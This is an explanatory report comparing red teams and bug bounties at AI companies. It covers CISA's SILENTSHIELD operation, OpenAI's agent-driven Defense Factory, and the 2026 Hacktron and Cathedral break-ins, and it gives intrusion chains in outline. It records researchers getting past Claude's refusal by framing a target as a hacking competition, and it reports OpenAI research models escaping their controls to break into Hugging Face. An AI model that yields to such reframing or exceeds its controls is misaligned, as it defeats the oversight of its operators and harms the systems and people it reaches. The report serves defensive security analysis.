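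Before the work starts, the company and the team agree on written *rules of engagement*. These list the systems and methods the team may use and what it must leave alone, such as a training run in progress or customers' conversations. The rules also name a few *trusted agents*, managers who know about the exercise and can stop it. If a guard catches a team member in a server room, a trusted agent can confirm who she is before anyone calls the police. If the defenders report something odd on the network, a trusted agent can check whether the team caused it, which security staff call *deconfliction*.

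A team that starts outside the company has to find its own way in, perhaps through a flaw in a website or by emailing staff a malicious file. In an *assumed breach* exercise, the company gives the team an ordinary employee's laptop and password on the first day. This saves weeks and shows how far an intruder could get with one account. At OpenAI, one account might have been enough to open the shared code repository that worried former staff.

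A red team can also imitate an insider. A team member with an engineer's permissions downloads documents unrelated to her job to see whether anyone notices. A bounty would never reveal that nobody noticed, because the software is working as intended. The team could also plant a harmless recorder in a meeting room and count the days until somebody finds it, or have someone apply for a job at the company under a false identity.

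From its first foothold, the team moves between systems, searching each machine for passwords and connections to other machines. It also leaves itself several ways to return in case the defenders close one. When it reaches the goal, it records proof and stops. The team then goes through its steps with the defenders, who compare them with what they saw at the time.

### Eight months inside a federal organisation

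In July 2024 CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, published a detailed account of an operation against a large, unnamed civilian federal organisation. The operation, of a type called SILENTSHIELD, took about eight months in 2023. For the first five, CISA's team mostly behaved like hackers working for a foreign state. CISA is allowed to test federal systems without warning the people who run them, but it has also tested organisations that invited it, such as the infrastructure operator in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024).

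The team's first way in was a web server with a known flaw in its Oracle software. The organisation had failed to install the patch for three months. From there the team built an attack chain out of ordinary mistakes:

1. On a server behind the website, it found old backup files that any user could read.
2. One file contained a scrambled copy of a privileged account's password, which the team worked out by trying a common list of words.
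3. Most servers in that part of the network had the same accounts, so the password opened many of them.
4. The organisation's own vulnerability scanner regularly logged in to every machine there. A carelessly written command in its routine let the team capture its password, which gave full control of all of them.

These servers ran the Solaris operating system, and the team had no passwords for the separate Windows network. So it emailed a malicious file to employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them opened it. From that person's computer, the team found a list of passwords that a former employee had left in a shared folder. Two of the accounts the team used had kept the same password for more than eight years. The team worked its way to a machine that senior administrators used, waited for an administrator with authority over the whole Windows network to log in, and took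 over that session. It could then copy the login credentials for the entire network.

The organisation's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection. The team also cracked a password at a partner organisation and used its access there to reach a computer at a second partner. CISA says regular audits rarely test such routes, partly because different organisations own the networks. The reported access to Claude Mythos Preview suggests that AI companies have a similar problem with their contractors.

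The defenders had several chances to notice the team. A fault in one of its hidden programs produced 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the monitoring tools did not flag it as abnormal. Security software blocked several of the team's tools, but staff did not always check the alerts. The Solaris administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on their servers without the security staff knowing. The red team watched them, moved its program to a different folder and address, and continued the operation.

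Once it had reached its main goals, the team imitated cruder attackers to attract attention. After five months, the security staff still did not appear to be investigating the team, so it introduced itself to them.

The joint review took the last three months. CISA's team met the defenders every week but did not tell them which files and machines it had used, so the defenders had to learn to recognise intruders by their behaviour. The defenders wrote a detection rule for one of the team's programs. The rule found several similar copies but missed the other six kinds of program the team was using to control machines. The organisation kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, so part of the evidence of a five-month intrusion was probably gone.

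### What a red team measures

A bug bounty's results are easy to count because each accepted report is one flaw, but assessing a red team's results requires several measures. SILENTSHIELD gives figures for only some of them.

| Measure | How to count it | SILENTSHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Paths found | Separate routes from a starting point to something valuable | One route to control of the Solaris servers and one to control of the Windows network, with an onward route to partners |
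| Time to detection | From first entry until the defenders recognise an intrusion | More than five months |
| Time to removal | From detection until the team has lost every way back in | No figure |
| Findings fixed | Share of the weaknesses found that the company has repaired | No overall share; the organisation removed over 30 per cent of its service accounts (accounts that programs use) and rebuilt clusters of servers |
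| Still fixed on retest | Share that holds when a tester tries the same attack again | No figure |

The detection figure is a minimum because the team ended the test by announcing itself. Intruders are hard to remove because they may have several ways in, and closing one leaves the others open.

The last two rows can differ a lot. Suppose a company lists 20 findings and marks 15 as fixed, but on a retest the team can still exploit three of those 15. The company would report that it has fixed 75 per cent of the findings, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

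One operation against a federal organisation is weak evidence about AI companies, whose systems are mostly newer. But AI companies also have forgotten files and busy people who don't read alerts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that significant flaws hide in every company's "tech debt", meaning old shortcuts that nobody has cleaned up.

### Employees or contractors, yearly or all the time

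A company can employ its own red team, hire an outside one or do both. Employees already know the systems, can test a new one the week it launches and can check months later whether a fix still works. But defenders get used to an internal team's techniques. In SILENTSHIELD, CISA found that the organisation's defenders were accustomed to catching the particular techniques of their internal red teams. CISA's team used different ones and evaded nearly all their detection. The usual remedy is to rotate the team's members, occasionally bring in outsiders and have the team change its methods during an operation. CISA's team varied its methods by using more than seven different hidden programs.

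Contractors bring methods they have used against other clients. They may also find it easier than employees would to tell a senior executive that a favoured project is badly protected, although they want to be hired again. Their main disadvantage is that they spend the first weeks learning what employees already know. Under RAND's SL3, the company addresses this by giving the external team access to its designs and code.

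How often a company tests also matters. If tests come every *T* months and each has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, the average time before one finds it is:

*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) months

If each test has a 50 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the flaw stays open for 18 months on average with yearly tests and a month and a half with monthly tests. A daily scan with a 5 per cent chance would find it in about 20 days on average. The formula assumes that each test's chance of finding the flaw doesn't depend on earlier results. This is roughly true when different people use different methods, but much less true when the same program runs again, because a scanner that cannot detect a certain kind of flaw today probably won't detect it tomorrow.

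Continuous testing by people also has a drawback, because defenders may start to assume that anything odd in the network is just the red team. A sensible compromise is to search for flaws all the time and run a secret operation once or twice a year.

### OpenAI's engineering drive

AI companies say little about their own red teams. No leading company appears to have published an account of an operation as detailed as CISA's, with dates and a list of what the defenders missed. OpenAI has disclosed much about its security work in 2026, but mostly about finding and fixing flaws.

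Reports differ on how many people OpenAI committed. Executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of its production engineers in August, according to a single source in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that OpenAI committed a quarter of its product engineers to a security sprint (a short, intensive drive). TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports that OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time. These are probably accounts of the same effort, but a lasting transfer would be a much bigger commitment than reassigning engineers for a few weeks.

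According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, the sprint involved more than 250 people and over 100 service areas. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI had gathered existing findings into a shared list, so staff probably already knew about many of these issues but had not had time to fix them.

The sprint grew into the Defense Factory, a standing operation in which AI agents do most of the routine work. Agents keep a list of the company's systems and search them for flaws. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the software, then find the team responsible and write a patch. People review important changes before they go live.

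Most of the agents' initial reports are of little use. OpenAI identified 37 per cent of findings as duplicates, and the agents reproduced only 19.5 per cent on running software. After that check, the false-positive rate was 0.81 per cent, so engineers could trust nearly every finding that passed. A suspected flaw that doesn't reproduce may still be real if the isolated copy lacks some part of the live system. OpenAI gives no total, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents confirmed a hundred flaws or many thousands.

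OpenAI had to undo only 0.53 per cent of the fixes, which suggests that they rarely broke anything. It is less clear how many removed the vulnerability they were meant to fix. Follow-up checks found that the fixes running across the company's systems did not fully match the patches engineers had accepted into the code. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* warns, in a note to a chart of completed repairs, that a finding recorded as complete is not proof of an independently verified fix. OpenAI has not published the share of fixes that held on a retest. Its *Defense Factory playbook*, which includes a six-week plan for starting a similar operation, recommends that other companies retest live fixes independently.

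Most of this work resembles a continuous penetration test more than a red team exercise, because it doesn't test whether anyone would notice an intruder. That matters more now that OpenAI has AI systems sort almost all of its initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them (Help Net Security, *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, 2026). This could prevent the failure in SILENTSHIELD, where staff left alerts unread. But if the AI dismisses an intruder's activity as harmless, a person may never notice it. A secret red team operation would be a good way to find out how often that happens.

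### The partnership with Cathedral

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, this time with Cathedral Systems, the security firm that had reported breaking into Anthropic the month before. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's teams, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses and test fixes. The Indian Express notes that the announcement came after Reuters asked OpenAI about its former employees' complaints, though OpenAI and Cathedral had presumably started negotiating before then.

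The work was still in preparation in early November, and OpenAI had published no results, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026). OpenAI also has not said publicly whether Cathedral may deceive staff, enter offices or work without the defenders' knowledge. If the defenders know when Cathedral is coming and work beside it, the sprint may find many flaws, but it will reveal little about how long an unexpected intruder could go undetected.

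### Testing by AI agents

OpenAI's tool for this kind of testing, originally called Aardvark, is now Codex Security. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, an agent reads a company's code, looks for possible flaws and tries to trigger them in a sandbox. It then explains each flaw step by step and attaches a patch for a person to review. In early use on OpenAI's own systems, the tool found a critical flaw in the login checks that keep customers' data separate. It also found a flaw that could let an outsider make a company's server send requests for them, much as Krut did with ChatGPT. OpenAI's security team patched these and many other flaws within hours, according to *Codex Security now in research preview*.

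Agents can also look for whole attack chains. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's models search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections as well as software flaws, and that the results help its staff test whether existing defences work. Such searches are well suited to finding the kind of mistake that exposed the organisation in SILENTSHIELD. An agent could search every shared folder each night for password files, which a person might need days to notice in a forgotten folder.

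Speed is the other attraction. In one example from OpenAI's playbook, the finance software company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days by having agents find and patch them while people reviewed the changes.

Agents under test can also go beyond their scope. In July 2026, OpenAI's research models escaped their controls and broke into real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For defensive work, OpenAI gives agents a new isolated environment for each run and discards it afterwards. It also decides separately how much work an agent may do and what the agent may change. It advises other organisations to begin with scans that cannot alter anything and to keep people in charge of decisions with serious consequences.

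### Weaknesses and remedies

The company usually sets the red team's goal, and it can easily choose one that misses its worst weakness. If it asks the team to reach the model weights from the internet, it won't learn that a contractor could have copied them from inside. Giving the choice to someone with less at stake, such as the board, reduces this risk. In some industries a regulator supervises the exercise. A company could also give its team a few weeks each year to pursue whatever looks most promising.

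A red team with a well-chosen goal still achieves little if nobody repairs what it finds. In SILENTSHIELD, CISA's team warned its trusted agents about the unpatched web server soon after getting in, but the organisation took over two weeks to install an available patch. At around the same time, working attack code for the flaw became public, and CISA learned that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw. To prevent such delays, a company can give every finding a named owner and a deadline, have someone other than the repairer retest the fix, and send senior managers a list of overdue repairs. Finding the right owner can take effort at a large company. OpenAI raised the share of assignments that teams accepted, but only to 90.6 per cent.

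Secrecy is harder to remedy, because a red team's report explains how to break in, and a company has good reason to keep it private until the flaws are fixed. Until then, outsiders have only the company's word that the test was demanding and that the repairs worked. CISA protected its target by not naming it, but a company writing about itself can't do that. The company could still publish the test's goal, the time it took to detect the red team and the share of findings fixed, and let an independent auditor read the full report. Companies can often publish more detail after a repair. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure* (2025) describes how a US government team combined two flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a trick that hijacks the AI itself.

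A red team can also make a company less safe. It collects working passwords, installs hidden programs and records which attacks succeeded, so anyone who stole this material could break in using methods that have already worked. CISA's team changed the password of a privileged account and altered firewall settings, and one of its programs malfunctioned on a live network. Using contractors adds to the risk because the company does not control their staff or computers.

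The company can reduce this risk by vetting the contractor's staff, giving them accounts that expire when the exercise ends, and recording their activity where they cannot edit the record. It can also require them to keep their notes on its machines. At the end, the contractor should hand over a list of every program it installed and every setting it changed, and someone else should check that the programs have been removed and the settings restored.

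## Two break-ins by outside researchers in 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 two young security firms broke into OpenAI and Anthropic without having been hired to test them. Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code in July, and Cathedral Systems told Anthropic in early October that it had reached the company's internal messages. Both firms got in through third-party software and sent their findings to a bug bounty. They worked much as a red team would, but without a contract saying how far they could go, and in Cathedral's case this ended in a public dispute.

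### From OpenAI's forum to its code

Hacktron researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini had spent some months looking for flaws at leading AI companies. *Hacking OpenAI* (Hacktron, 2026) explains that they chose OpenAI's community forum because its members log in with their OpenAI accounts. With this arrangement, called *single sign-on*, one login opens several services. If OpenAI had set it up badly, whoever controlled the forum might be able to enter members' other accounts.

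The forum runs on Discourse, software that a separate company makes and hosts for OpenAI. Hacktron had previously found Discourse hard to attack, so this time it looked at the outside components that Discourse uses. On 23 July it found a flaw in libheif, a free library that decodes a photo format. A change to the library's code had removed the flaw the year before, but nobody had labelled the change as a security fix or given the flaw a CVE number. That may be why Debian, the version of Linux that Discourse's software runs on, was still distributing the old code.

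The break-in itself took place on Saturday 25 July (times are in UTC):

1. Between 5:00 and 6:00, the team used an uploaded image to take control of the forum.
2. Between 8:00 and 10:00, it reported to OpenAI's bounty that control of the forum gave access to active members' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.
3. Between 13:30 and 15:30, it took over the account of an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's code. It had Codex submit a harmless *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, in OpenAI's main internal repository. It added this proof to its report and stopped testing.
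4. At 22:49, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side, about 14 hours after the first report.

Jungco (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* that the breach took under 72 hours, which Hacktron counts from its first discovery to its access to the repository. Once the team controlled the forum, it needed less than 11 more hours, including time spent on the report.

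Former OpenAI staff had complained that so many people could read this repository. Hacktron says it chose a pull request to prove its access without looking at any code. Employees can also connect Slack and email to these accounts, so an intruder might have been able to read those too.

OpenAI limited what a forum login could access and ended the affected sessions, according to India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*. Replacing Discourse would not have been enough, because a break-in at any other service that used OpenAI's login would have exposed accounts through the same weakness. Discourse replied to Hacktron's separate report on the Sunday and had a fix ready on the Monday. It also began processing images in a sandbox. Debian published its update for Debian 13 on 8 August.

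OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500, the top of its ordinary range for the most severe flaws. The November increase came too late to apply. In a comment that Hacktron added to its account of the attack, OpenAI says that the award was for the flaw in its own systems and that its bounty explicitly excluded testing against the forum, so the first half of the attack was out of scope.

The second half may have broken the rules as well. Hacktron's own timeline shows that it took over the employee's account several hours after first reporting the flaw, although Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that the researchers halted testing immediately after gaining access. If OpenAI still required researchers to use only their own accounts, Hacktron could have complied by stopping at the report and showing the same weakness with an account it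 had created. But then it would have had no proof that the weakness led to OpenAI's code, which is what made the finding so alarming.

### What the AI models contributed

Hacktron began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The model found that the installed copy of libheif lacked some security fixes, and it wrote an attack that worked only when the researchers switched off a standard memory protection. Several more sessions failed to get past that protection. On the evening of 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which produced a working attack on a local computer within three hours. The team then left Opus 5 running on its own against a test Discourse forum that Hacktron had set up, and the model broke in within a few hours.

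The new model solved in hours a step that the researchers had tried several times with the older one. The comparison wasn't controlled, since they had already spent more than a day on the problem when they switched models. For defenders, this means a flaw that is too hard to exploit one day may become practical to exploit the next, even if the software and the attackers stay the same.

Anthropic's restrictions on Claude did not prevent the attack. Tom's Hardware says the team had a version authorised for security work, with some restrictions relaxed. Hacktron says Opus still refused to write attacks on remote systems until the researchers presented their test forum as part of a hacking competition.

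People made the important choices. They picked the forum, suspected it would lead to a more valuable target, and carried out the attack on OpenAI. Hacktron estimates that people spent a few hours on the work and says skilled guidance remained important.

Skilled labour was still much more expensive than the AI. Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on tokens for the whole of HEIF Heist, a two-month project that targeted the same image library at Slack, Meta and other companies. Adapting the attack to each new company usually took a day or two. OpenAI's reward was more than twice the project's token bill, but it comes to about $1,080 a month for each of the three researchers.

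Hacktron sent thousands of images during the project and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them, but it knows of only one company, Shopify, that noticed. Others may have noticed without telling Hacktron. Repeated crashes in a program that handles strangers' files are a warning sign that a company can look for, even when it doesn't know about the underlying flaw.

### From business software to Anthropic's messages

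Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral in 2026. The Washington Post broke the story after its journalists reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. When that failed, Cathedral turned to the commercial programs that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and its AI agents found ways in within 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* attributes the failed attempts to human researchers. If so, Cathedral changed both its target and its method, so the agents' success doesn't prove that they are better than people at breaking into the same system. The business programs may have been easier to break into.

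Cathedral used these programs to reach meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

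The Slack messages would probably interest a foreign intelligence service more than anything else Cathedral reached. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports that an Anthropic developer had resigned publicly in September, saying that the company took unjustified risks by discussing critical work on services such as Slack. Pay data is less sensitive, but it could help a spy decide whom to approach with an offer of money.

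Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. That is a better result than the federal organisation in CISA's exercise achieved in five months. But "some" means the monitoring may have missed a good deal, and Anthropic's statement leaves out how long Cathedral had been inside. If Cathedral labelled its requests with its HackerOne name, as the bounty's rules require, part of its traffic was also easier to recognise than a real intruder's would have been.

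Anthropic then switched off the affected services until their makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and informed federal officials. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that there were no signs that anyone else had used the flaws. Cathedral also notified the makers. The makers' names remain secret for security reasons, so other customers cannot tell from the news whether they use the same programs.

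### The dispute over Cathedral's conduct

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Anthropic also says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security. Cathedral says in its report that it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

Both companies could be right, since a team can read very little and still leave steps out of its report. The omission would matter even if Cathedral meant no harm, because a company that doesn't know every machine and account the researchers used can't be sure that it has closed every route or warned everyone whose data they saw. AI agents make it harder to write a complete report from memory, because they can take more steps in 12 hours than their operators could follow. If Cathedral kept an automatic log of each step and handed it over, that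 would resolve most of Anthropic's complaint.

It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic paid for the findings. Even without the dispute, Cathedral might have earned very little, because Anthropic may pay only $100 when another organisation makes the fix.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI start-up Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He told the Post that connecting outside applications to company systems remains an acute problem for the whole industry, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Other security researchers were less impressed by the role of AI and, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*, blamed the break-in on poor basic hygiene in Anthropic's use of outside software. Their explanation is compatible with Stamos's view, and it is still worrying because it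 suggests that ordinary methods can be enough to break in.

The most quoted reaction came from an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration, who said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. TechRadar objects to that description, since Cathedral is a specialist firm that builds tools for attack and defence. The official's inference is still sound, because a leading state agency has more people and money than Cathedral and needn't follow any bounty's rules. But a state that copied Cathedral's route would only reach what Cathedral reached, and the official's reported comparison of Anthropic's technology with nuclear weapons fits the models better than the salary records.

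### What each company stood to gain

Cathedral had reasons to make the break-in sound serious. It sells security services, and Inc. Russia reports that three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with it. The administration also works with the firm on simulations of AI-related attacks. Investors have put $160 million into Cathedral and value it at $1.4 billion. Its board includes the investors Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, who supported Trump and DOGE.

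Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer. A source close to the firm says he took part in Pentagon discussions about what would happen if a foreign state obtained a leading AI company's research. The Pentagon has been at odds with Anthropic over the company's refusal to develop autonomous weapons. A report that alarmed Washington about Anthropic was likely to please Cathedral's existing customers, though none of this suggests that the firm invented anything. Within weeks Cathedral also had a partnership with OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals.

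Anthropic had an equally strong reason to make the break-in sound minor. The news appeared hours after it filed for its stock-market listing, and prospective shareholders would want to hear that its most valuable assets were safe. The best-supported parts of the story are therefore those each company admitted against its own interest. Anthropic confirmed that outsiders got into internal systems and customer records, and there are no reports of Cathedral claiming to have obtained the weights, although that would have been a far better advertisement.

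### The shared weakness

In both cases the researchers avoided the company's own software, which was the harder target. Hacktron exploited a component of a product that OpenAI had connected to its login system, and Cathedral exploited business programs that Anthropic had connected to its internal data. The more access a company gives an outside program, the greater the risk that program can pose. OpenAI could not have found every flaw in libheif, but it could have prevented a forum login from opening an employee's Codex account.

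The same weakness has appeared in less friendly cases. After the reported access to Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier in April, Anthropic said it had detected no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. OpenAI also suffered a real supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that the victim trusts. Through an attack on the programming tools called TanStack, the intruder reached two employees' devices and some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, OpenAI says the intruder took a limited number of login credentials but no other information or code, and that it found no evidence that anyone had used those credentials afterwards.

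A single flaw in shared software can also be used against many companies. TechRadar's *The prophecy is fulfilled* (2026) notes that Hacktron traced the same image decoders to Slack, Meta, GitHub's business product and several popular tools for building websites. Many of these programs include libheif only as a component of another component, so their owners may not know they have it. Heath Mullins of the security firm ExtraHop says that because so many organisations have built their work around a handful of AI providers, a breach at one becomes a problem for everyone who depends on it.

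Bounty rules cover these connections badly because a company cannot give strangers permission to attack somebody else's servers. Researchers who obey the rules will therefore tend to leave the connections untested, though criminals and spies will still attack them.

OpenAI has since dealt with part of the problem by hiring Hacktron. Zhang, Hacktron's chief executive, announced in *Partnering with OpenAI* that the firm's researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers and give priority to connections with third-party services. OpenAI is therefore paying for the kind of test that its bounty had ruled out, but on agreed terms.

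### Red-team work for bounty pay

Hacktron and Cathedral both worked like red teams, since each kept going after finding the first flaw to see where it led. But the bounties would have paid them nothing for days of work if they had failed.

Most individual bounty hunters could not afford to work this way for long, but a security firm has other sources of income. Hacktron had raised $2.9 million by May 2026, and its *Media* page lists more than 20 press reports from the first six days after the OpenAI story broke. It then got the partnership. For a firm in this position, the $6,500 bounty matters little as income and is mainly a chance to show what the firm can do.

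The AI companies get skilled teams almost for free this way, but the teams also have a motive to go further than a good report requires. A newspaper will write about access to OpenAI's code or Anthropic's Slack messages, but probably not about a badly configured login that could have led there. If a company pays a fair price for a report of the badly configured login, researchers have less reason to show what they can reach through it, although publicity would still tempt a firm looking for clients.

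A contract would have changed how the teams worked more than what they were able to find.

| | Hacktron at OpenAI | Cathedral at Anthropic | A contracted red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Bounty excluded the forum | Bounty invited testing; Anthropic says Cathedral broke its rules | Written limits, plus consent from any outside firm whose servers the team attacks |
| Contact during the test | Report on Bugcrowd, then messages to friends at OpenAI on X | Reported afterwards through the bounty | A trusted agent who can answer at any hour |
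| Record of activity | Hacktron's published timeline | Incomplete, according to Anthropic | Logs that the client can check |
| Stopping point | One harmless pull request | Minimal access to data, according to Cathedral | The agreed goal, or an order to stop |

Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) describes OpenAI's scheme for giving its cyber models to professional testers, who agree on the boundaries of each job with the client. Safeguards may include logging, monitoring and human oversight, but no fixed set applies to every job. A badly written contract could leave a client in the same dispute that Anthropic is having with Cathedral.

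A contracted team could also have found OpenAI's login weakness without attacking Discourse. In an assumed breach exercise, OpenAI would have given the team control of a test copy of the forum and asked what they could reach from there. This would have avoided the out-of-scope attack and any question about whether it was lawful. It would also have taken less work, because most of Hacktron's effort went into breaking into the forum.

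But a company that wants to protect its code is unlikely to start by testing the forum where customers swap tips. Hacktron started there because it was free to choose its target and suspected that OpenAI had trusted the forum too much. A team can easily lose that freedom if its contract lists the systems to test, so a good contract states the goal and lets the team propose how to reach it.

### What remains untested

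Neither team showed whether an intruder could have copied the model weights. OpenAI says its shared repository contains no weights, and Hacktron stopped before looking for a way from the repository to the servers that hold them. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach the weights. Strong barriers may have stopped Cathedral, or it may never have tried, which would fit its claim that it kept its access to a minimum.

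The cases therefore provide little evidence about the estimate that leading companies are at roughly SL3. Hacktron's team of three was smaller and had much less money than the OC3 attackers whom an SL3 company should be able to stop, but RAND's scale measures the protection of weights, which a company could guard well while leaving its messages exposed. The break-ins are stronger evidence of weak protection for research ideas, which staff discuss on Slack and write into code.

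Hacktron also didn't test whether it could have changed OpenAI's software. A pull request is only a proposal, and an intruder would still have to get a backdoor past whatever checks OpenAI makes before accepting it. A red team could test those checks with a harmless change disguised as a routine correction.

Neither team stayed long enough to show how the defenders would handle an intruder who was trying to remain. Hacktron announced itself within hours, and Anthropic cut off Cathedral on the day it noticed the activity. A spy with the same access might have read messages for weeks to learn which engineers could open the weight servers, then gone after their accounts one at a time. Anthropic could test its defenses against such a spy by giving a team the access Cathedral had and several months to reach a decoy copy of the weights.

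## Comparing what bounties and red teams find

Hacktron and Cathedral got further into OpenAI and Anthropic than most bounty hunters get into any company, but a company can't work out how to divide its security budget from two break-ins. It would need results from many searches. Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of bounty reports, nearly all about browsers, websites and other ordinary software, whereas the public evidence on red teams consists mostly of pooled summaries and a few individual accounts, such as CISA's. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the results of a bounty and a red team on the same systems.

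In the research on bounties, outsiders find many flaws cheaply and tend to find different ones than employees do. It is less clear whether they find the flaws an attacker would use.

### The price of a flaw

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190. Bounty hunters found 28 per cent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's.

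Finifter and his co-authors estimated that a developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day, including overheads, while rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, according to Network Computing. Each company got about a quarter of its listed fixes for roughly the price of one employee, who could hardly have found that many alone. The Chrome and Firefox figures cover only rewards, not the time engineers spent reading reports and rejecting the bad ones.

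Part of the saving came from not paying hunters for searches that found nothing. Most hunters who earned anything earned a single reward, and hunting typically paid less than a full-time job.

The US government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, cost about as much per flaw as Chrome's. It covered five Pentagon websites in April and May 2016, according to *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016). The 1,410 participants sent 1,189 reports, and the Department of Defense accepted 138 as valid and unique. The pilot cost $150,000, including the fee for HackerOne, which ran it and sorted the reports. That is less than $1,100 per flaw (US Digital Service, *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*).

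The department also estimated that an outside firm would have charged $1 million for a similar audit. At that price the firm would have needed to find about 920 flaws to match the bounty's cost per flaw. But the audit never took place, so nobody knows what the firm would have found.

Many of the 138 flaws were probably easy to find. According to Naked Security, the first report arrived after 13 minutes and nearly 200 arrived in the first six hours. The most common flaw was cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The highest reward for a single flaw was $3,500, for one that let an outsider send commands to a website's database. A competent firm would have found many of the same flaws, so the bounty is best seen as a cheap way to clear a backlog of ordinary mistakes from public websites.

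### Would employees have found the same flaws?

A bounty is worth more if it turns up flaws that the company's own staff would have missed. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison. It covers 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, going back to 2008, and 6,066 on Firefox, going back to 2012. Outsiders sent 48 per cent of the Chromium reports and 30 per cent of the Firefox ones.

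In both browsers, employees' and outsiders' reports differed significantly in type of flaw, severity, programming language and the part of the browser affected. In Chromium, employees most often reported code that accessed memory outside the area set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory the program had already released. About 79 per cent of outsiders' Chromium reports were about versions in general use, compared with 50 per cent of employees' reports.

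Atefi and colleagues also measured how often a second person independently reported the same flaw. In versions in general use, this happened to about 9 per cent of flaws in each browser. In versions still under development, it happened to 4 per cent in Chromium and 12 per cent in Firefox. More people would have found the flaws if they had stayed open, but developers fixed a fifth of them within five days of the first report. The low rates therefore don't show that a flaw would have stayed hidden if the first hunter had missed it.

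Bounty hunters and attackers also looked for somewhat different things. Attackers are known to have used only 37 of the Chromium flaws and 18 of the Firefox flaws. These were more often severe and more often in versions in general use than the flaws outsiders reported. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, in which hunters rarely reported flaws. The samples are small and leave out any attack that nobody noticed. Still, they suggest that a company should pay extra for the kinds of flaws attackers use, rather than assume hunters will look for them anyway.

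None of this shows what would have happened without the bounties. Employees might have found many of the same flaws a few months later, or attackers might have found them first. Google has records of flaws found both internally and externally, but its researchers still call this a major open question.

### How hunters respond to money and new targets

A bounty brings in most of its findings early. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that weekly discoveries fell roughly in line with this formula:

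discoveries in week *t* ∝ *t*<sup>−0.4</sup>

By week 10, a typical programme was getting about 40 per cent as many discoveries a week as in its first week, and by week 100 about 16 per cent. There were exceptions, including Twitter's programme, whose rate stayed almost constant.

Hunters have good reason to move on to other programmes, because each further flaw in a programme was harder for the same person to find and the rewards did not rise fast enough to make up for it. Hunters who spread their work across programmes did better. A programme with more hunters also found slightly more flaws per hunter, so Maillart and colleagues advise companies to keep recruiting new people rather than concentrating on retaining the best ones. They also suggest drawing hunters' attention to major software updates, much as OpenAI's bonus for new features does.

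Studies disagree on whether new programmes take hunters away from old ones. Maillart and colleagues found, in their simplest model, that each new programme was associated with about one fewer report a month at each existing one. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used more than 3,800 monthly observations from HackerOne's private records and found no significant effect. But Sridhar's earlier thesis, also titled *Hacking for Good*, found that new programmes reduced reports to existing ones.

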